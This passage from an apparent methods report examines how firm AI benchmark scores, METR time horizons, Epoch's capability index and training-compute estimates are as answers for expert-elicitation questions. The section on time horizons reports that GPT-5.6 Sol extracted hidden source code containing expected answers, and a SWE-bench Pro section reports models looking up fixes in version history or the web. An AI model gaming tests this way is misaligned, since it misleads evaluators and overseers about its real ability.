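| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks fixed |
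| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 20 revised |
| 4.1 | By November 2026 | 66 | Same tasks, updated checks on the answers |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 12.1% higher with Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than on version 2.0, although only the tasks had changed (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

A scoring rule can also change after publication. On ARC-AGI-3, the score for a level is the square of h/a, where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. At launch in March 2026, the baseline came from the second-best of about ten people. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline rewarded luck, since one unusually short run could set the standard for everyone. If the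 second-best person needed 10 actions, the median person 12 and the model 100, the new baseline raises the model's score on that level from 1% to 1.44%.

In the March version of the foundation's paper, the best model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.37%. In the April version it was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%, and Gemini had 0.40%. The launch post from ARC Prize (2026) gave 0.26% as its headline figure for frontier AI. Though these differences are small, an expert who gave 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.45% would have the answer in her third bin under the March version and in her top bin under the April version.

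### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model has the same probability p of solving each of n tasks, independently of the others. The standard error of its score, the typical distance between the score in one test and p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a model's true success rate is p = 0.8, so p(1 − p) = 0.16. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which gives a standard error of √(0.16/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has 43 tasks, which gives √(0.16/43) = 0.061, or 6.1 points. About 95% of results would fall within two standard errors of the true rate, or roughly 76 to 84% on the larger test and 68 to 92% on the smaller one.

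| True success rate | Standard error, 500 tasks | Standard error, 43 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 points | 7.6 points |
| 80% | 1.8 points | 6.1 points |
| 95% | 1.0 point | 3.3 points |

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which has 43 problems, two of them public. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, normally scores models on the other 41, so 98% probably means 40 correct out of 41. For that result, an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to just under 100%.

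These figures treat the tasks as a sample from a large pool of similar tasks, which is right if the question is how good the model is at that kind of work. If someone reruns the same test on the same tasks, the score usually varies less, because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. With pᵢ for the chance on task i, the standard error of a rerun is

SE(rerun) = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

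Suppose a model always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Its average is still 80%, but the rerun error is 1.0 point on 500 tasks and 3.4 points on 43 tasks.

Differences at the top of a leaderboard are often within this noise. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about six points, and a different set of similar tasks could easily have changed the order.

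If a seed question asks for a model's success rate and the analyst takes one run as the answer, chance can put that answer in a different bin from the true rate. A question about a published figure doesn't have this problem, because that figure is the correct answer even if it includes noise. Suppose a model's true success rate is 80% and an expert's median estimate is 83%. A single run will score above her median about one time in three on a 43-task test, and about one time in twenty on a 500-task test.

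### Faulty tasks

More tasks reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the tasks or the answer keys are wrong. Even careful benchmark developers can badly underestimate how many are. Expert mathematicians write and review FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch AI once estimated, from second reviews of a random subsample, that about 1 in 20 had an error. In May 2026, its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. In the hardest tier, 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, so a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% if each error made a correct answer count as wrong.

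Faults can also raise a score, and the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro show both effects. They give models real problems from software projects and run tests to decide whether the fixes work. OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers filter an earlier set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, and most of these faults were tests that required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name.

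The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, and the audit does not show how many of the 362 tasks outside the hard group are faulty. The same study found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on remembered release notes. Nobody knows how far the points lost to wrong tests offset those gained from memorised answers.

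An analyst can still put bounds on the damage. If a share f of the tasks is faulty and the published score is s, the score on the sound tasks lies between

(s − f) / (1 − f) and s / (1 − f), or 100% if that is smaller

The best score on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%. If f, the share of faulty tasks, is 16.4%, the score on the remaining tasks could be anywhere from 77% to 97%. The lower bound assumes that the model passed every faulty task, and the upper bound assumes that it failed them all. Neither bound accounts for memorised answers.

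OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI settled on roughly 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That category is narrower than OpenAI's, which also included tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model's pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72 to 100%. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

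Some models may have succeeded by looking up the answer. Cursor, which makes coding software, examined successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8. Hyrax (2026) reports that in 63% of them the model had found the fix in the project's version history or on the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings for a similar reason.

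Older tests have smaller faults that went unnoticed for years. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found 63 wrong answers in the key, as EconoTimes reports in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is 1.2% of the questions tested, which matters when leading models are a point or two apart but is too little to change most experts' ranges.

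### Which scores can serve as seed answers

A past score is a firm answer if the question names its source document and the test conditions. "What did GPT-6 Astra score on ARC-AGI-3?" has at least twelve answers, but the only answer is 62.7% if the question asks for the score ARC Prize published on 3 September 2026 for the semi-private games, at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The question also needs a sentence on what the harness allows, or it partly tests whether the experts know ARC Prize's terminology.

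The best scores to use in questions come from evaluators who test every model under one published set-up, on a numbered version of a benchmark with several hundred tasks that someone outside the developer has audited. Few benchmarks meet all these conditions. If an analyst has to compromise, a small test is often less of a problem than a vague definition, because a question can allow for noise in a published score but can't supply harness details that were never published. Developers' own scores are usable if the question asks what the developer reported. The experts answering it would then have to allow for a favourable harness, which is reasonable to expect of people who know the field.

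Scores from faulty benchmarks are harder to justify as seeds. The published number is still a fact, but the best experts may miss it because they understand the models well. Before June 2026, an expert who correctly judged how many research-level problems a model could solve would have overestimated its FrontierMath score, because the answer key was wrong. The classical model would have lowered her weight because of the benchmark's mistake. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, with leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. An analyst could then keep a score as a seed only if the two figures are close.

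Scores near 0 or 100% also make poor seed questions. Once experts know that a benchmark is nearly solved, they will all give similar narrow ranges, and half a point can decide which bin the true score falls in. Questions about which model leads are unsuitable too, because the classical model requires a numerical answer and the order often depends on noise or the scoring rule. Time horizons and combined indices are based on benchmark results, so they have the same problems.

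For an unpublished score, the analyst also has to specify the benchmark version and decide what happens if the benchmark changes before the answer arrives. Revisions are common. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a second version of CritPt and a reduced set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which originally had 2,500. Terminal-Bench had four new versions between May and November. If a question asks about its leading score six months ahead, the version it names could easily be replaced before then, so the analyst should choose an evaluator who is likely to keep running the old version, or ask about a result that is only weeks away.

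## How firm are time horizons and combined capability indices?

Some of the most quoted figures on AI progress are parameters of statistical models that researchers fit to many test results, so they are less direct measurements than benchmark scores. An AI system's figure can change when researchers add tasks, correct their code or test other systems, even if the system itself has not changed.

### How METR fits a time horizon

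METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, and takes the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, an expert usually estimates one. The AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve for the probability of success:

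p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, whatever β is. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

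h(80%) = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first time horizons for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Together they imply a very flat success curve, with a β of about 0.58. On this curve, the model has a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and still has a 33% chance on a 16-hour task. When the curve is this flat, small differences in success rate make large differences in the horizon. If the model had solved 60% of the tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes instead of 50%, with the same β, its 50% horizon would have been twice as long.

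### Four values for Claude Opus 4.5

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, original software (December 2025) | 289 min | 110 to 1,268 min |
| Original tasks, new software | 270 min | 106 to 1,258 min |
| New tasks, new software (January 2026) | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |
| After the correction of March 2026 | 256 min or more | |

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) updated its task suite and replaced the software that runs the tests. It revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

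On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in the fit. The procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat and lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction shortens recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would reduce Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 to 256 minutes, below its original value. If an expert's median was 300 minutes, the answer would have been below it in December, above it in January and possibly below it again in March.

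The 95% interval is much wider than these changes because it shows how far the estimate might move if METR drew a different set of tasks. It is the right guide to how well we know the model's ability, but it exaggerates how much a published figure is likely to change. One of the main researchers behind the original paper, writing for METR (2026) in January, thinks many people overstate how precisely METR measures ability.

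### At the edge of the task suite

The estimates become much less stable when a model can solve most of the tasks. None of METR's tasks takes a person longer than 30 hours, so for the strongest models the data say little about where success falls off, and the shape of the curve has to fill the gap. METR's March analysis shows how much Claude Opus 4.6 depends on choices that a careful analyst could have made differently:

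| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd, because a better record produces a shorter 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the logistic curve has to flatten to fit those failures, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

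The correction for human times is rougher. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are therefore probably overestimated, though METR can't say by how much. The drop on private tasks is almost entirely due to a few public AI research engineering tasks at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

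All five values lie inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends mostly on how METR counts cheating. In June, METR (2026) found that Sol broke the rules more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR considers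 none of the three estimates robust. An expert could know Sol's abilities well and still miss the answer by a factor of 24 by assuming a different rule.

These are close to the newest values METR has published. As of August 2026, the latest entry in the update log on its live page was from 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. METR doesn't promise to test every model and publishes only estimates it is confident in, so a seed question about the next model's horizon may never have an answer.

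METR is also no longer the only organization that uses the term "time horizon". In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with horizons that OpenAI derives from work inside the company. At 80% success, OpenAI's horizons grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A question that doesn't name METR could therefore have two very different answers.

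### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

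where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

METR fits each model separately, so testing a new model doesn't change the horizons of the others. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the index of every model tested on that benchmark. Epoch warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose data haven't changed.

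Epoch sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty. It may choose different anchors in future. "What is GPT-5's ECI?" would be a useless seed question because the answer is 150 by definition.

The shifts between editions have been small. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported Epoch's values for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as 161 and 160. Epoch AI's table of about 1 September lists them at 162.5 and 161.7. Changes in method can shift scores a little more. Aigazine reports that in March Epoch stopped scoring each setting of a model separately and began using the model's best result across settings. An Epoch AI edition with separate settings lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 for high reasoning effort, while the September table lists it at 141.1. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so the 2.3-point difference equals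 about two months of progress.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch changed to a Bayesian model, which produces a probability distribution for each model's capability. The published ECI is now the mean of that distribution, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the change was made to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. Some of the old intervals looked strange. In September, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The upper end matched the ECI of Claude Opus 4.8, which was released eight months after Qwen3-Max.

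The new method also has a stricter entry rule, which requires a model to have at least four scores between 10 and 90%. A model that scores near 0 or 100% on almost everything could drop out of the index even if its results haven't changed.

### A new version of the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages scores from a set of benchmarks. On 7 September 2026, four days after GPT-6 Astra's release, the company updated the index to version 4.3. Astra's score fell from 61 to 53, though the model had not changed. At 53, it tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1.

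The order changed too. According to users who discussed the update, the old version had placed Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Claude Opus 5, which contradicted other benchmarks and their own experience. Some suspected that Artificial Analysis had hurried the update because the old result looked wrong. If they were right, the revision moved the ranking towards what experts already believed, rather than in a random direction. An expert who ranked Astra first would have been marked wrong in the first week of September and right in the second.

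### Do ratios and rankings survive better than levels?

A ratio, such as how many times longer one model's horizon is than another's, would not change if a revision multiplied all the values by the same factor. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, and its comparison gives both the old and the new value for seven of them, which is enough to check whether this happened.

| Model | Original suite (min) | Time Horizon 1.1 (min) | Change |
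|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The revision changed the seven models' horizons by a median factor of 1.29 and the ratios between them, across all 21 pairs, by a median factor of 1.53. Much of the difference comes from the two GPT-4 versions, whose horizons fell while the others rose. Among the five newer models, the ratios and the horizons changed about equally, by factors of 1.18 and 1.17. A ratio cancels any change the revision made to both models, but it includes their separate changes, which here were just as large.

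The ranking held in all 21 pairs. This is only limited evidence that it is stable, because most of the models are far apart, and the two GPT-4 versions went from a clear gap to almost a tie. Opus 4.6 probably also keeps its rank with a smaller lead. Its standard horizon is twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. Most models' horizons move by only 5 to 10% on private tasks alone, so the ratio there is probably about 1.2.

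Growth rates, which are also ratios, changed too. METR's new suite lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. In a November 2026 report, METR used Anthropic's benchmark index to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving than before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the result as 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, whereas an earlier Anthropic document gave 1.7. METR attributed the difference to data from newer, unreleased models. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report, so analysts can't recompute the figure.

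Ratios of ECI values are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch recommends comparing differences instead, and Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro stayed at about one point from June to September while both values rose. Close rankings are also uncertain. In September, GPT-5.2 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.09 points, but each value had an interval of roughly two points either side. Time horizons and the ECI can also disagree. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are practically tied in the September ECI table, while METR's second suite gives Opus 4.5 a 50% longer time horizon.

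### Wording a question about a modelled figure

The safest seed asks for a model's published value in a named edition. For example, the answer to "What 50% time horizon, in minutes, did METR publish for Claude Opus 4.5 on 29 January 2026?" will still be 320 if METR later revises its estimate. The question should define the measure and give a reference value from the same table, such as 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise it partly tests whether the expert remembers METR's scale. For the same reason, a question about the ECI should state the index's two anchors. It can ask how many points a model scored above GPT-5.

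If the analyst expects a figure to change before the answer arrives, the question can ask about a ranking instead, in the form of a count. For example, of the seven models in METR's comparison, two had a longer horizon than o3 on both the original suite and the new one. Counting the models above a fixed threshold is less safe, since two exceeded 100 minutes on the original suite and four on the new one. But a rank count over seven models has few possible answers, so many experts will give the same one, and a longer list includes near-ties that a revision can reverse.

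One or two questions per source are enough. The time horizons of all five newer models rose when METR changed its task suite, and an expert who misjudges how METR measures task length will probably err in the same direction on all five. Five horizons from one table would therefore be dependent seed questions of the kind Calleo warns about.

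## How well is a model's training compute known?

Only a model's developer can measure how much computing went into training it, and most leading developers keep that figure secret. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had a training-compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its public database, or 38%. Epoch AI also lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train, the threshold in the EU's AI Act for models that pose systemic risks. It took the figure for one of these models from a developer's announcement, estimated 24 from other evidence and gives no figure for the remaining eight. The answer to a seed question about a leading model's training compute will therefore usually be an outsider's estimate.

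### Counting the operations

For a language model, the simplest estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The documentation from Epoch AI explains the 6. When the model reads a token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again.

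Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.79 × 10²⁵

Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. The match is so close that Meta may have used the same formula, in which case its figure confirms the arithmetic but is not an independent measurement. The figure covers only pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word, not the later stages that turn it into an assistant.

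The formula is less accurate for small models. Epoch counted the operations in the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, or 38% more. Nearly all of the excess comes from the tables that turn words into lists of numbers, which hold many parameters but need almost no arithmetic. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, those tables hold too small a share of the parameters to matter.

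A much larger error is possible with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) correctly counts the active parameters and gets 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An expert who knew only the advertised size would get 4.1 × 10²⁵, which is 31 times too high. An expert could also give half of Epoch's figure by counting a combined multiply-and-add as one operation, because Epoch counts it as two.

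### Chips, speed and time

When the number of parameters or tokens is secret, an analyst can start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. Epoch says that it is typically 30 to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. For example, OpenAI said that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second, and a utilization of 30%:

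2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹

At 50% utilization the answer would be 1.35 × 10²². Arithmetic precision can matter more. Epoch estimates that the unreported precision and chip settings for the medical model MedBERT could change the result by up to a factor of four.

The two methods give similar estimates when the developer has published the inputs. For Llama 2 70B, Epoch gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from Meta's reported chip-hours and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP from the parameter and token counts. For closed models, the number of chips and the length of the run are also uncertain. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports of both.

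Chip-hours also give the training cost. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to train Grok 4. At a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, that comes to about $490 million. Epoch also got $490 million by adding the electricity bill to the share of the chips' purchase price that the run used up. Both calculations start from the same chip-hours, so their agreement supports the price per hour but not the number of hours. Epoch says its chip-hour and FLOP estimates for Grok 4 rest largely on statements from xAI that were "often vague".

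The chip-hours and the FLOP figure for Grok 4 don't quite match either. Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 990 trillion operations a second, so 246 million hours would produce that total only at about 57% utilization, which is above Epoch's typical range. xAI may have used a lower-precision format for part of the run, or one of the figures may be somewhat off.

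### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For many closed models, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the amount of compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks.

Epoch could test the method only on models whose compute was known, by hiding that figure and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵, against an actual 3.8 × 10²⁵. Its worst estimate was for DeepSeek-V2, at 4.6 × 10²⁴ against an actual 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method overestimates compute for developers that get better results from the same amount, so Epoch did not use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch also avoids it for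 reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computing when they answer.

Two methods give very different estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently from benchmark scores. But to estimate OpenAI's spending, Epoch used a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, because it had better evidence for the cluster size and duration than for the FLOP. The middle of both ranges, at 40% utilization, gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the low end of both, at 30% utilization, gives 9 × 10²⁵, which is more than the listed figure.

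Some evidence from inside OpenAI supports the higher estimate. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute and that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, Epoch's GPT-4 estimate implies about 2.1 × 10²⁶. The benchmark method may have failed here because the curves flatten near the top, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

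The gap also affects other published facts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By the cluster estimate, GPT-4.5, released the same month, probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP too.

### Epoch's confidence grades

Epoch attaches a grade to each entry in its database and defines the grades by 90% intervals:

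| Grade | 90% interval | Range if the estimate is 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | Developer reports the details, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Number format or another important input is unclear |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Hardware and training time are both guesses |

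One grade covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of the three. The compute figure for an entry graded Likely may therefore be more certain than the grade suggests. A directly reported total, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1 405B, also has much less uncertainty than the factor of three that a grade of Confident allows.

The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses different labels (high-precision, low-precision and speculative) and attaches no intervals to them. Nine of its 33 models are high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Here are some examples from the November 2026 version, with Grok 4 added from Epoch's other pages:

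| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Parameters and tokens |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Developer's announcement |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Hardware and training time |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
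| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Apparently benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| o3 | None | Speculative | OpenAI's resources and earlier models |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Not on the list | xAI's statements, scaled up from Grok-3 |

Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o have the same training compute figure, but Llama's is practically certain, while GPT-4o's could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The labels and grades don't always match. GPT-4 is the example of a Speculative estimate in Epoch's documentation, but it is listed as low-precision.

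Some entries also depend on others. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch instead recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵, reasoning that the model must have used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. Without that judgment, Inflection-2.5 would fall below the list's threshold, and a revised estimate for GPT-4 could change its position again.

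### Changes to the definitions

The meaning of the grades has changed. In Epoch AI's older manual, the *Epoch Database Guide*, "Speculative" meant that an estimate relied on several assumptions that could be wrong, and the grade had no stated range. Epoch AI switched to 90% intervals in June 2024, according to its changelog. The older guide also gave training costs in 2020 dollars, while the current documentation uses 2023 dollars.

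Epoch AI's definition of a "frontier model" is inconsistent too. In July 2026 its database page defined it as a model among the top ten by training compute at its release, but the November documentation uses the top five. The changelog lists only a clarification of the criterion in May 2025. A question about how many frontier models were released in a given year could therefore have two answers.

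The database's changelog records changes to the documentation, not to estimates for particular models. Each entry shows the date of its last change but not the old value. An analyst who wants to score experts against a particular version of the database should save a copy on the day of the interview.

### What counts as training

Even a developer with complete records could give several correct totals for one model, depending on what it counts. Epoch's total includes pre-training, fine-tuning, and the compute of any earlier model that the developer built on. If a company adapts Llama 3.1 405B for a few thousand dollars, Epoch's total for the new model includes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used. Epoch doesn't count such variants as separate large models. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model.

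Until about September 2024, most language models took around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), so post-training made little difference to the total. Developers then began to use much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching set goals. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would go from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. Although a question about GPT-4 can leave this open, a question about a recent model has to state whether the answer includes reinforcement learning.

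Few developers publish how a model's training compute divides between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's claim that it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch's totals for the two models differ by less than a tenth, so they don't show how much of either was reinforcement learning. The share can also look different in chip-hours than in FLOP, because in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training text one token at a time, which usually leaves the chips further below their peak speed.

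The total normally excludes experiments and failed runs, because Epoch counts only the final run that produced the released model. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Epoch estimates from press reports that the company's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025. Work lost when a run crashes is usually excluded too, because the 6ND formula counts each token once per planned pass, and Epoch's preferred measure of utilization includes only operations that affected the finished model.

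Synthetic data makes training compute harder to define, and Epoch regards the right treatment as unsettled. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models during post-training. By the formula, pre-training the 8-billion-parameter version took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Including the large model's training compute makes the total more than 50 times as high. DataHub's *API Access*, which describes a copy of Epoch's data from March 2026, lists separate columns for post-training compute, base-model compute and the compute used to generate synthetic data. Asking about one of these columns avoids the ambiguity if Epoch has filled it in for the model.

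### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

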